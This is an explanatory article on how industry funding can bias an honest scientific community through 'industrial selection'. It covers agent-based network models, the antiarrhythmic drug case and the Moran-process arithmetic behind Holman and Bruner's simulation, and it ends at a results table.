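# Industrial selection: how funding honest scientists can bias a scientific community

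## Background: how models represent a community of scientists

Industrial selection is a way of biasing a scientific community through the choice of whom to fund. A company with a stake in a question funds researchers whose existing methods tend to favour the answer it wants, without asking anyone to change a method or hide a result. The extra money lets these researchers run more studies and train more of the next generation, and their findings take up a larger share of the literature. Holman and Bruner argued in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) that such funding can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it.

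Their argument is partly historical and partly based on a formal model. The model belongs to a line of work in economics and philosophy that began with a simpler question, which didn't involve companies. Researchers asked whether a group of honest and competent scientists who share their findings can still come to agree on the wrong answer.

### Agent-based models

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many simple agents follow stated rules and the modeller observes the group's outcome. The agents can represent people, institutions or microorganisms. Social scientists built early models of this type in the 1970s and 1980s to study segregation and cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), the sociologist Nigel Gilbert first applied the method to science in 1997, and philosophers took it up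 about ten years later. In their models, an agent usually represents a scientist. The rules determine what she investigates, whose results she hears and how she changes her mind. The community's conclusion depends on how the agents affect one another over many rounds, rather than being set by a rule.

Chance plays a large part in such a simulation because any experiment may succeed or fail. The modeller therefore runs the same set-up thousands of times and counts how often the community ends up with the right answer, then changes one rule and counts again to see what difference it makes.

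Philosophers model scientific communities because they can't run controlled experiments on them. From the 1950s, for example, the American tobacco industry paid for and promoted research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease. Historians have documented the campaign from the companies' own papers, and policy on smoking did change slowly. But Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) point out in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* that it might have changed slowly even without the campaign, because smoking was a settled habit among doctors and legislators too, and the companies gave significant sums to politicians. We can't observe what would have happened without the campaign, but in a simulation the modeller can remove the industry, keep everything else the same and run the history again. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland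 and Albarracin (2026) give much the same reason for modelling whether science does better when rival theories exist side by side. People have mostly argued about that question from historical cases, because a direct test on real science is so hard to arrange.

A simulation can also represent scientists who differ in their beliefs, contacts and habits, all of which can change over time. Economists and philosophers had earlier used equations to describe how scientists divide their labour, but equations become unmanageable in such cases. The philosophers' models leave out most of what goes on in a real laboratory, so how much they can establish about real science is disputed.

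### The two-option problem

These models centre on a problem from gambling. A gambler faces two slot machines that pay out at different rates. She does not know which is better and can find out only by playing. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. If she settles early on the machine that has paid best so far, she may choose the wrong one, but testing both for a long time wastes money on the worse one. This is usually called a trade-off between exploitation, which means using the option that looks best at present, and exploration, which means trying the others to learn about them.

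In *Learning from Neighbours*, the economists Bala and Goyal (1998) studied what happens when many people face such a choice at once and each can see how her neighbours fare. One of their examples was African farmers deciding whether to give up a crop whose yield they know for a new seed whose yield they do not. They showed that everybody in a connected society earns the same in the long run, so if the options differ in value, everybody ends up choosing the same one. Whether it is the better one depends on what people believed at the start, who observes whom, and how much a trial of each option reveals.

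The philosopher Kevin Zollman put scientists in the place of the farmers. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), describes medical researchers who have an old treatment, whose success rate they all know, and a new one that may be somewhat better or somewhat worse. Weatherall and colleagues later used the same arrangement with an old option that succeeds half the time and a new one that succeeds slightly more often, though the scientists cannot be sure of that. A run of the simulation goes like this:

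1. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is the better one.
2. She applies whichever treatment she now thinks better, a fixed number of times, and records the successes.
3. She reports her results to the colleagues with whom she has a link in the network, and hears theirs.
4. She revises her belief in the light of everything she has seen and heard, and the next round begins.

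The run ends when no scientist uses the new treatment any more, or when every scientist is almost certain that it is better (Zollman set the threshold at a probability of 0.9999). In other versions of the model, the scientists don't know either success rate in advance and keep a separate estimate for each.

The second step matters most for what follows. Modellers call these scientists myopic because they never try an option they think is inferior just to learn about it. This behaviour can be reasonable. A doctor who believes that one drug works better has a good reason to prescribe it to the patient in front of her. And where everybody shares results, each researcher would rather leave the unpromising option to somebody else, since she will learn the result anyway.

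### How a scientist learns from trials

Scientists in these models revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability theory that determines how far a new observation should move an earlier belief. For an unknown success rate the rule comes down to counting. Write the scientist's belief as if it were a track record of α successes and β failures, whether or not she has ever run a trial. (The technical name for a belief of this shape is a beta distribution.) Her estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). When she then runs n trials and sees s successes, she adds the successes to α and the failures to β, and her new estimate is

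(α + s) / (α + β + n).

Suppose a scientist's belief about a new treatment is equivalent to having seen 5 successes and 5 failures, so she estimates its success rate at 0.50. She treats 10 patients and 7 of them recover. She now has 12 successes and 8 failures, which raises her estimate to 12/20 = 0.60. This is halfway between her earlier estimate and the 0.70 she just observed, because her earlier belief carries as much weight as the ten patients. If she had started with the equivalent of 50 successes and 50 failures, the same ten patients would have raised her estimate only to 57/110, or about 0.52.

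A scientist counts her colleagues' results exactly as she counts her own. If a colleague reports 4 recoveries among 10 patients, the scientist whose estimate was 0.60 now has 16 successes and 14 failures, and her estimate drops to about 0.53. Zollman notes that the scientists in his model update only on the outcome of an experiment and infer nothing from a colleague's choice to run it.

Such a scientist can give up on a better treatment too early. Suppose the old treatment works for 48 per cent of patients, which she knows, and the new one works for 60 per cent, which she does not know. Her initial estimate for the new treatment is 0.50, so she tries it. If 4 or fewer of her first ten patients recover, her estimate falls to 0.45 or below and she goes back to the old treatment. The chance of this happening is about 17 per cent. She then gets no more evidence about the new treatment from her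 own patients, so she will keep her low estimate permanently unless a colleague reports encouraging results.

By contrast, a scientist who overestimates the new treatment keeps using it, and her failures accumulate until she notices the mistake. This is why, in Zollman's simulations, a community always reaches the right answer when the old treatment is better. It can go wrong only when the new treatment is better but looks worse at first.

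### Settling on the worse option

A whole community can make the same mistake, as a small example from Zollman shows. Four researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but by chance both trials give weak evidence against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four researchers hear of both results and update, and their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Since all four are now below one half, nobody tries the better treatment again, although each researcher reasoned correctly from the evidence. Given that the new treatment is better, this happens with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the researcher who started at 0.66 had not heard about her colleague's trial, her own result would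 have left her at about 0.56 and she would have run a second trial. A favourable result would then have returned her to 0.66 and given her evidence to share with the others. Temporary disagreement protects a community because somebody keeps testing an option that the others have abandoned, which gives later results a chance to correct misleading early ones.

Who talks to whom therefore makes a difference and, surprisingly, more communication can make a community do worse. Bala and Goyal found an early hint of this. In an infinitely long line of people who each see only their immediate neighbours, the probability that everybody ends up with the worse option is zero. If everyone can also see a small "royal family", that probability is above zero, because one unlucky streak in the family can mislead the entire population.

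Zollman tested whether something similar holds for groups of realistic size. He compared three networks: a ring in which each scientist hears from two neighbours, a ring with one member whom all the others also hear, and a complete network in which everyone hears everyone else. Over 10,000 runs for each, and at every group size he tried, the first ring found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often. He then examined every possible network of three to six scientists. Among the networks of six, having few of the possible links was the best single predictor of success.

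The reason is how discouraging results spread. Zollman compared the complete network of six scientists with the most reliable network of that size, at moments when only one scientist was still using the new treatment. The chance that nobody would be using it a round later was almost three times as high in the complete network.

Sparse communication also slows the spread of accurate results. When the complete network reached the right answer, it did so in far fewer rounds than sparser networks, and Zollman concluded that reliability trades off against speed. Which matters more depends on the case. Researchers also dispute how often less communication helps, which is the subject of *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017).

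More generally, a community can benefit from disagreement, and a thin network is only one way to preserve it. Philosophers call the useful kind transient diversity, meaning a range of approaches that lasts while the group is still learning and then gives way to consensus. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to teams of every sort and includes individual inertia and noisy communication among the other things that can produce it. The diversity has to be transient because a community that is still divided long after the evidence has become clear has also failed to learn, though less disastrously than one that agreed too soon on the wrong thing.

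In the original model, only chance can mislead the scientists, because a given option has the same success rate for all of them. If the new treatment works for 60 per cent of patients, it does so whoever runs the trial. When two scientists report different figures, the difference is due to chance and will shrink as they treat more people. A scientist can therefore safely count a colleague's trials as her own, and it does not matter which of them runs more. Real researchers who study the same question often use different methods, and some methods favour one answer however many trials anyone runs. Later models therefore drop the assumption of a common success rate, and Holman and Bruner's adds a funder who can choose among the scientists.

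## What industrial selection is, and what it is not

Holman and Bruner argue that three conditions are enough to tip an honest community towards a company's preferred conclusion if nothing counteracts them. The first is that researchers start out with different views about how to study the question, since a funder can choose among scientists only if they differ in a way that matters to it. The second is that the community rewards merit, so that people who produce more gain more influence. The third is that the company can fund some researchers and not others.

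A company that knows a laboratory's methods can guess what the laboratory will find. Under the merit system, the extra studies the company funds earn the laboratory posts, students and seats on committees, as they would for any productive laboratory. If every laboratory used the same method, the company would have no reason to prefer one over another. If a lottery distributed the company's money, laboratories with favourable methods would gain no advantage from it. Natural selection is similar in that an environment changes a population without changing any individual animal.

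### The antiarrhythmic drugs

Holman and Bruner's example is a group of heart drugs that American doctors once prescribed widely. Holman (2015) gives a longer account in *The Fundamental Antagonism*. Many people's hearts produce occasional extra beats, a form of arrhythmia, and studies had linked these beats to a higher risk of death. In 1978 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown told a meeting of America's cardiologists that extra beats help cause cardiac arrest. If so, suppressing them might prevent it. Doctors already had drugs that could suppress extra beats, which they used to treat patients with a sustained and dangerously rapid heartbeat.

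Lown was cautious about using these drugs more widely. He warned that they sometimes made an arrhythmia worse, and he thought the vast majority of patients with extra beats needed no treatment. He sorted arrhythmias into five grades and would treat only the two most severe. When his group tested a drug, they looked at whether patients died.

Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic, and they judged a drug by whether the extra beats became rarer. This is a surrogate endpoint, something researchers measure in place of the outcome patients care about. Surrogates are common in medicine; AIDS researchers, for example, used counts of a type of immune cell in place of survival. A trial of arrhythmia suppression took days or weeks, whereas a trial of survival took years and cost far more. Some researchers took a middle position, testing whether a drug could block a heart attack they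 induced electrically. Their trials were short but invasive, and tended to make the drugs look less effective than suppression trials did.

The manufacturers stood to lose a lot of money if Lown was right. According to Holman, Lown's restrictions would have excluded nearly 85 per cent of the patients they hoped to sell to.

When drug companies looked for academic partners, they approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. Manufacturers also convened a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, should evaluate such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Three of the talks dealt with measuring efficacy. One speaker said that measuring whether a drug prevented cardiac death was "unreasonably expensive" and described how arrhythmia suppression could be used as a substitute measure. Another argued against using Lown's grades in research, and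 Morganroth explained how to analyse arrhythmia data. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them. The FDA accepted suppression as a measure of efficacy. Companies kept paying for studies that used it, and it slowly became the default in the field, even among researchers without industry money.

Winkle then changed his mind about the drugs. One of his patients on encainide developed a rapid heartbeat that did not respond to the usual treatments. He reviewed 140 other cases and found ten further serious incidents, some fatal. Three journals rejected his report before the *American Heart Journal*, whose editor he knew, published it. Holman and Bruner write that companies cancelled their contracts with him. In Holman's earlier account, the manufacturer 3M broke off talks about future trials and no company hired him again. In neither account did anyone smear him or stop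 him from working.

Morganroth, meanwhile, had grants from 3M and at least twelve other manufacturers with a stake in the matter. He published prolifically and was then invited to write textbooks, organise symposia and sit on FDA panels. 3M also paid for him to travel the country teaching doctors. The company could not legally advertise its drug for patients without symptoms, but it could sponsor a doctor who sincerely recommended treating them.

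The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, finally tested whether the drugs kept heart-attack survivors alive. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann 2021) quotes the figures. Of 730 patients who took encainide or flecainide, a similar drug, 56 died (7.7 per cent) within an average of ten months. Of 725 who took a placebo, 22 died (3.0 per cent). These figures leave out people who died in the first two weeks, when every patient took a drug so that the investigators could check that it suppressed the extra beats. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of deaths, if not hundreds of thousands.

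### Which came first, the view or the money

Holman and Bruner's case for selection rests on the order of events. They compare a paper that Morganroth published in 1978 with one from 1986, when he was working with industry, and find that he recommended the same methods in both. On their account, the companies found someone who already held these views and gave him the means to run more trials and reach more people, rather than paying him to change his mind. Holman and Bruner insist that such researchers were not hacks, noting that many of them took leading roles in the trial that exposed the drugs' dangers.

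This is good evidence about Morganroth's methods but weaker evidence about other researchers' methods. Two years earlier, Holman had written that for many of the experts who advised the FDA, it is difficult to tell whether they held a convenient view because they worked for industry or worked for industry because they held the view. A stable method also doesn't show how a funded researcher weighs bad news. At one panel discussion, a cardiologist who also had 3M funding asked what would happen if later studies found far more deaths among patients on the company's drug. Morganroth replied that this was a decision for when somebody had done those studies. His answer is consistent with both sincere enthusiasm and a wish to keep a dozen sponsors.

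The companies did more than choose whom to fund. 3M published a single dosing trial six times under different academic lead authors and persuaded the FDA to approve its drug for more patients than the agency had intended. Some early trials that recorded sudden deaths went unpublished. The history therefore can't show how much of the harm came from selection alone. Holman and Bruner accept that there were conflicts of interest and argue only that they were not the main cause. They built their simulation to test whether selection could do the damage without corruption, and the simulated scientists could respond to money only by running more trials.

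### Other ways to influence research

Most criticism of company money concerns other kinds of influence. They can occur together, but they work differently:

- Fraud means inventing or falsifying results. In the popular picture, which Zocalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* calls simplistic, a company's agent brings a scientist a briefcase of cash and the scientist publishes what the company wants.
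- Corrupted judgement means that money alters how a researcher designs, analyses or reports her work, whether or not she notices. In *The Views of Researchers on the Alcohol Industry's Involvement in Science*, a scientist who had worked with the industry warned that dependence on funding can subtly affect which analyses a researcher chooses.
- Buried research is finished work that a company keeps from the public. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, sponsored two trials whose reports mentioned the risk of misuse, and according to *Pills and the damage done* neither report appeared in print.
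- Selective publication means running or gathering many studies and making only the favourable ones public. In the 1950s a tobacco-industry committee sent out pamphlets about real and often independent studies that happened to find no link between smoking and cancer.
- Biased study design means choosing a set-up because it will favour one answer. Leefmann discusses researchers who tested bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, on a strain of rats that is insensitive to oestrogen, although the suspected harm worked through oestrogen.
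- Industrial distraction means funding or spreading sound research on other causes of a harm, so that people blame the company's product less. Coca-Cola did this when it paid for research on exercise and obesity.

In industrial selection, the researcher does the kind of study she would have done anyway and reports all of it, and the company changes only how much of this work gets done. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* compares sponsorship to a megaphone for interests that already match the sponsor's. The same experiment can be a case of biased design or of selection, depending on its history. If a laboratory had used the insensitive rats for years for its own reasons, and a company had funded it because it used them, that would have been selection.

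Distraction is the closest relative of selection. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, use a small probability model to explain why it works even on people who reason perfectly. Suppose that obesity has two possible causes, sugary drinks and sedentary living. The probability that obesity rises is 0.1 if neither is at work, 0.8 if one is, and 0.9 if both are. A learner starts with a probability of 0.6 that sugary drinks are a cause and 0.4 that sedentary living is. She hears that obesity has in fact risen, which makes both causes more likely, and her probability for sugary drinks climbs to 0.77. Then she reads good research that convinces her that sedentary living is a cause. The rise in obesity now needs less explaining, and her probability for sugary drinks falls to

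(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63.

Statisticians call this explaining away. She has made no mistake, and one could object that accurate facts give a learner a more accurate picture. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that the company chooses which facts reach her, so she hears a great deal about exercise and too little about soda. On their account, the harm comes from this imbalance, since anyone should conclude 0.63 from the exercise research alone.

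They describe two further versions, in which a company promotes a supposed remedy, as tobacco firms did with filter cigarettes, or stresses the side effects of an unwelcome policy, as allies of the oil industry have done with wind turbines and birds. Promoting a remedy usually requires false claims, because a remedy that worked would not need propaganda.

Companies often combine distraction with selection. Coca-Cola advanced the careers of academics who already agreed with its message about exercise. In the 1960s the sugar industry paid Harvard doctors for a literature review that stressed the risks of fat in heart disease and played down those of sugar. When this became widely known in 2016, many people called it a conspiracy, but two historians answered that the doctors had already published the same view. They added that John Yudkin, the main scientist on the other side, received money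 from the dairy and egg industries. Zocalo Public Square points out that the doctors' earlier publications clear them of selling their opinions but don't rule out industry influence, because selection works by funding people who are already convinced.

The antiarrhythmic case shows selection without distraction. The dispute was about how to measure whether one group of drugs worked, and the companies didn't try to interest cardiologists in another cause of death. Distraction can also occur without selection, when a company only publicises research it did not help fund.

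### Hard cases

Funding counts as industrial selection only if it goes mainly to researchers whose existing methods favour the funder's conclusion and does not change those methods or the results. These two requirements are enough to decide most difficult cases.

Industrial selection does not depend on the funder's intent. Suppose a company honestly thinks arrhythmia suppression is the best measure of a heart drug and funds the people who use it. If the company is mistaken, this counts as industrial selection, because its money goes to the same laboratories as a cynical company's would and shifts the literature in the same direction. If the company is right, the same process brings the community closer to the truth and there is no bias. A charity or a ministry with a favourite theory could have the same effect as a company.

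Choosing a method because it is cheap still counts as industrial selection if the method happens to favour the funder's conclusion, since the reason for the choice doesn't change where the money goes. It doesn't count if the method favours neither side. In the antiarrhythmic case, the researchers who used cheap methods also got favourable results, so it is hard to say which attracted the companies. Winkle lost his support after he found deadly side effects, but by then he had also begun much more rigorous studies, which would presumably have cost more, so either could explain the loss. It would be more telling to see whether a company went on funding a cheap method that kept producing unfavourable results.

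Dropping a researcher after bad news also counts as industrial selection, provided the funder only stops paying. Winkle could still study the drugs and publish, though with fewer resources. If a company had used a contract to withhold his findings, it would have been burying research. If his colleagues had seen what happened to him and softened their own reports, money would have corrupted their judgement. Researchers are likely to notice when a colleague loses his contracts, so a company that drops people for bad news will probably affect their judgement too.

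A researcher who, to win a renewal, switches to a method her sponsor prefers falls outside the definition, because the money has changed her method. The effect on the literature may be the same as that of selection, and an outsider can distinguish the two only by looking at what she did before her first grant, as Holman and Bruner did with Morganroth. Students are harder to classify. A student who learns to run suppression trials because a large, well-funded laboratory had a place for her has not abandoned any method of her own, and Holman and Bruner treat such cases as part of selection. But a student who chooses the laboratory because companies like its methods is already adjusting to the money.

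The method need not be bad in any of these cases. As Leefmann notes, counting extra heartbeats was an adequate way to find out whether a drug suppressed them, but not whether the drug helped patients, which is what cardiologists used the method for.

### Whether a community can be biased when each study is sound

If every researcher is honest and every study meets the standards of the field, it isn't obvious where the bias could be. Holman and Bruner quote industry scientists who call suspicion of their work "completely irrational", because they trained at the same universities and under the same teachers as everyone else. This is a fair answer to an accusation of corruption, but not to the argument about selection, whose premise is that they are as honest and well trained as their colleagues.

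One philosophical account looks for the fault in what researchers claim. Reutlinger (2020), in *What is Epistemically Wrong with Research Affected by Sponsorship Bias?*, holds that sponsored research goes wrong when researchers make false claims about how far their data support a hypothesis. On the usual probabilistic view, data E support a hypothesis H if

P(H | E, K) > P(H | K),

where K is what the researchers already know. They must also take account of all the data from their own experiments. A study of the arthritis drug Celebrex failed this requirement, because the researchers claimed that it had fewer side effects than its competitors on the strength of the first six months alone. The full data did not support the claim.

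Leefmann applies this account to the antiarrhythmic drugs and finds that the researchers who ran the industry's trials were not at fault under it. An ordinary researcher accepted, like most of her field, that suppressing extra beats saves lives. Given that belief, evidence that a drug suppressed them raised the probability that it would help patients. Favourable studies far outnumbered contrary ones, and no scientist can recheck everything her colleagues have established. She claimed no more than her evidence and background beliefs supported. The experts at the conference can still be faulted under the account, because they endorsed suppression as a measure of efficacy when the evidence for it was inconclusive. Leefmann grants this, but objects that the account treats their decision as a mere error and cannot explain how commercial interests helped bring it about.

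For the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, the fault is instead breaking a research community's shared standards to get a preferred result. This account seems to fit the case even less well, since the industry's trials followed the accepted standard and the critics departed from it. Leefmann's solution is to look at how the field adopted that standard. The conference failed to give dissenters a proper hearing, which broke more general rules about how scientists should reach agreement.

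Leefmann's reading of what happened is plausible, but it still blames an individual, Morganroth, for using his position as conference chair to prevent critical discussion. Even if he had run a scrupulously fair conference, the companies could still have paid only for suppression trials, and after some years the journals would have held far more of them than they otherwise would.

In that case the bias would lie in the collection of studies, not in any one of them. A pollster who telephones a single district can record every answer faithfully and still misjudge the country. Similarly, a doctor who reads every study of a drug and weighs each one fairly will get the wrong impression if a company's money has determined which studies exist. Holman and Bruner write that some communities would produce biased results even if all their members were "epistemic angels".

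De Melo-Martín (2019), in *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences*, doubts that it helps to speak of industry bias. She argues that when sponsored research lacks integrity, the cause is a mechanism that can distort research no matter who pays for it. When company money changes what scientists study, she thinks calling this bias obscures the real problem. Her first point is right about selection, which any funder can cause. Her second point applies less well, because selection affects how scientists answer a question as well as which questions they take up. She also makes an exception that could cover selection. She holds that no single project can have an epistemically incorrect agenda, but that a whole field's agenda can be called biased if the field fails to give a comprehensive picture of what it studies.

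If a field can be biased in this way, the usual evidence about funding is harder to interpret. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, notes that it is difficult to prove that money swayed a particular researcher, and that the evidence consists of correlations between funding and results across many studies. Selection could produce such a correlation even if no researcher had been swayed. To tell whether money swayed researchers or selected them, one has to know what they were doing before they were funded.

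## The original model and the arithmetic behind it

Holman and Bruner's history of the heart drugs could not rule out that company money had affected the researchers' judgement without their noticing. They answered this doubt with a simulation, in which the modeller sets, and so knows, what every scientist is doing before the money arrives. A grant only lets a scientist run more trials.

### The rules

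The model builds on a 2010 version of Zollman's model in which the scientists do not know either option's success rate in advance. The community has 20 members. Option A succeeds half the time (p_A = 0.5) and option B succeeds 45 per cent of the time (p_B = 0.45). For the heart drugs, B means giving a patient the drug and A means leaving the patient untreated, so the manufacturer gains if the community comes to prefer B. The scientists test, share results and update as in Zollman's earlier model.

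Holman and Bruner made three changes to this set-up before they added a company. In Zollman's model, everybody runs the same number of trials. Holman and Bruner instead assign each scientist a productivity, which is the number of trials she runs each round. It can be any number between 50 and 100, all equally likely, so the average is 75.

They also let scientists who test the same option differ in how often they record a success. Scientist i has her own success rate for each option, p_i^A and p_i^B. The program draws the first from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0.5 and the second from one centred on 0.45, both with variance σ². If the standard deviation σ is 0.05, about two-thirds of the scientists have a success rate for B between 0.40 and 0.50. If σ is zero, everybody's rate for B is exactly 0.45.

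Careful researchers can still differ in these ways. Holman and Bruner have in mind researchers who measure success differently, as when one cardiologist counts extra heartbeats and another counts deaths. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, add background assumptions, education and available equipment as sources of difference, and give an example from chemistry. A group of chemists reported a reaction that seemed to work with an iron salt, then retracted the report when other groups could not reproduce it. The reagent they had bought contained unnoticed traces of other metals that turned out to be essential to the reaction.

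More trials don't correct an error caused by a scientist's method. A scientist who runs 75 trials of B a round has 3,750 results after 50 rounds. By then chance typically shifts her observed rate by less than 0.01, but the error from her method hasn't shrunk. Two scientists with different methods can therefore grow more certain of different success rates. Their colleagues still add everybody's successes and failures together, without asking how anyone obtained them.

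The third change is turnover. In each round there is a probability of 0.02 that one scientist, picked at random, leaves and a newcomer takes her place. The program gives the newcomer random initial beliefs and a random productivity, but she copies both success rates from a scientist already in the community, as a student learns methods from a teacher. If E_k is the productivity of scientist k, the chance that the newcomer copies k is

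E_k / (sum of E over all the scientists she could copy).

A scientist who runs 100 trials a round is therefore twice as likely to train the newcomer as one who runs 50. Holman and Bruner took this rule from biology, where it is called a Moran process and describes how a trait spreads through a population of fixed size. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) compare the choice of parent to a roulette wheel on which fitter individuals have larger sections. In Holman and Bruner's model, more productive scientists have the larger sections. A newcomer adopts her teacher's way of measuring but not her opinion, so a laboratory can't directly pass on a preference for B.

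Finally, there is a company, which funds scientist i if

p_i^B > p_B + T,

where T is the funding threshold. Each scientist it funds runs F extra trials a round. With T = 0.03, the company pays anyone whose method gives B a success rate above 0.48. Only the method counts. A scientist whose method flatters B gets the money even if she currently believes in A and spends the grant on testing A. The company is also assumed to know everybody's success rate exactly, which Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto changed in a later model.

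### What the simulations found

The main results are shown in a graph that plots the proportion of scientists who use the better option against the variance σ². Its three curves show funding boosts of 0, 20 and 100 extra trials, all with a threshold of 0.03. A boost of 100 trials more than doubles an average scientist's output.

Without any funding, the community does worse as its methods become more diverse. When σ², which measures this diversity, is zero, A looks better than B under every scientist's method. As σ² grows, more scientists have a method under which B looks better, and they mislead their colleagues and train newcomers to measure as they do. Holman and Bruner write that at moderate values of σ² many runs end with every scientist using B, the worse option.

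The settings determine how many scientists have such a method. A scientist's two success rates are independent draws whose averages differ by 0.05. The chance that her rate for B exceeds her rate for A is therefore about 4 per cent when σ is 0.02, 24 per cent when σ is 0.05 and 36 per cent when σ is 0.10. It stays below one half however large σ becomes. Without funding, diverse methods produce errors in both directions, and slightly more of them favour the truth.

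This makes it a little surprising that an unfunded community does so badly. With σ at 0.05, if all 20 scientists tested both options equally and pooled everything, their errors would mostly cancel, and the chance that their average method favoured B would be less than one in a thousand. But each scientist tests only the option she prefers, and in a sparse network she hears from few colleagues, so a handful of unusual methods can dominate what she learns about B. Turnover adds another risk, because methods that favour B can spread by luck when several newcomers in a row copy them.

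The curve for a boost of 20 lies below the unfunded one, and the curve for a boost of 100 lies lower still. Holman and Bruner conclude that even low values of F and T make the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option. When σ² is zero, funding makes no difference, because no scientist has a rate above 0.48 and the company finds nobody to pay. Even if it paid everybody, the extra trials would all run at B's true rate of 0.45.

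The gap between the unfunded curve and a funded one is the effect of selection. The communities on both curves have the same diversity, turnover and way of learning, so any harm that diversity does without a company is already included in the upper, unfunded curve. Holman and Bruner report the same general pattern in both dense and sparse networks. They give the results only as curves and don't say how many runs they averaged for each point or how many rounds a run lasted, so it is hard to judge how large the gap is at realistic levels of diversity.

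Exact sizes matter less if the purpose is to refute a general claim. An essay on idealised models in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* treats the simulation as a counterexample to the idea that industry money corrupts science by corrupting researchers. The essay concludes that the model shows this idea is false, but that conclusion is too strong if the idea is about what companies have actually done. The model does establish that industry money can mislead the community without corrupting researchers.

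### How strong the selection is

Holman and Bruner don't calculate how much the company's money changes in a single step, but it can be worked out from their rules. The figures below are this report's own, calculated by applying standard formulas to the paper's settings, with σ at 0.05 (a variance of 0.0025) and the threshold at 0.03.

To get funding, a scientist needs a success rate for B above 0.48, which is 0.6 standard deviations above the average. In a normal distribution, about 27 per cent of values lie that high, so the company can expect to fund five or six of the 20 scientists. The funded scientists' success rates for B average about 0.511, and the others' average about 0.427. The average for the whole community is still 0.450, since the company has changed nobody's method. But 0.511 is higher than A's average of 0.500, so B would look better than A to anyone who learned about B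 only from funded scientists.

Now suppose somebody leaves. The newcomer is more likely to copy a productive scientist, so her expected success rate for B is the community's average weighted by trials. With a boost of 100, funded scientists run 175 trials on average and the others 75, which gives

(0.274 × 175 × 0.511 + 0.726 × 75 × 0.427) / (0.274 × 175 + 0.726 × 75) ≈ 0.466.

With a boost of 20 the result is about 0.454, and with no boost it is 0.450, the same as the existing average.

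Biologists have a general formula for shifts of this kind, called the Price equation. When offspring copy their parents exactly, it takes the form

change in mean = Cov(productivity, success rate) / mean productivity.

The covariance, written Cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and is zero if they are unrelated. The formula follows from the copying rule. The newcomer's expected success rate is the average of productivity times success rate, divided by average productivity. Subtracting the ordinary average success rate leaves the covariance divided by average productivity. In the example, the covariance between productivity and the success rate for B is about 0.33 with the smaller boost and 1.67 with the larger. Dividing these by average productivity, which is 80.5 and 102.4 trials respectively, gives shifts of 0.004 and 0.016, as before.

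Without a company, the covariance is zero on average because the program assigns productivity without regard to method, so methods become more or less common only by chance. The company creates a covariance by giving extra trials to one kind of method.

Smaldino's *Five Models of Science, Illustrating How Selection Shapes Methods* gives three conditions for scientific methods to evolve: they must vary, the variation must affect survival or reproduction, and newcomers must inherit it. In Holman and Bruner's model, σ provides the variation and the copying rule provides the inheritance. The second condition is met only when the company arrives, because a scientist's method has no effect on her career until there are grants.

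The formula also helps explain why the company does better with a modest threshold, which lets it support a sizeable minority of scientists. Raising T makes the funded group more favourable to B but also smaller. At T = 0.10, the funded scientists' rates for B average about 0.569, but only 2 per cent of scientists qualify, and a boost of 100 shifts the newcomer's expected rate by only about 0.003.

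The shift of 0.016 applies only to the newcomer, who is one of 20 scientists, so her arrival moves the community's average by less than 0.001. These shifts accumulate because a newcomer who copies a funded scientist's method will also qualify for funding, so there are likely to be more funded scientists to copy when the next scientist leaves.

### Whether the funded methods take over

No new methods enter the model, so the methods that qualify for funding will eventually either displace all the others or die out. The theory of the Moran process gives the probability of each outcome. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that five of the 20 scientists qualify at the start and that each scientist has the average productivity of their group. Let r be the productivity of a funded scientist divided by that of an unfunded one. Then r is 1 without a boost, 95/75 (about 1.27) with a boost of 20,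 and 175/75 (about 2.33) with a boost of 100.

A replacement can enlarge the funded group by one, shrink it by one or leave it as it was. In the standard Moran process, a loss is 1/r times as likely as a gain, whatever the size of the group. Traulsen and Hauert derive a general expression for the probability that a group takes over from the ratio of losses to gains. When this ratio is always 1/r, the probability that i individuals take over a population of N is

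(1 − r^−i) / (1 − r^−N).

If r is 1, the expression reduces to i/N, so a group without an advantage takes over with a probability equal to its initial share. Five scientists out of 20 (i = 5, N = 20) then have a 25 per cent chance. The smaller boost raises this to about 70 per cent and the larger to about 99 per cent.

Holman and Bruner's replacement rule differs slightly from the standard one. In the standard process, the program picks a parent from the entire population and then removes somebody at random. In their model, a scientist leaves first and the newcomer copies one of those who remain, so nobody can train her own replacement. Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics*, show that removing someone first weakens selection a little. In this example, their transition probabilities give 68 and 98 per cent instead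 of 70 and 99.

| | No boost | F = 20 | F = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded methods take over, standard Moran process | 25% | 70% | 99% |
| Funded methods take over, Holman and Bruner's order of replacement | 25% | 68% | 98% |
| The last surviving method favours B over A | 23% | 42% | 56% |

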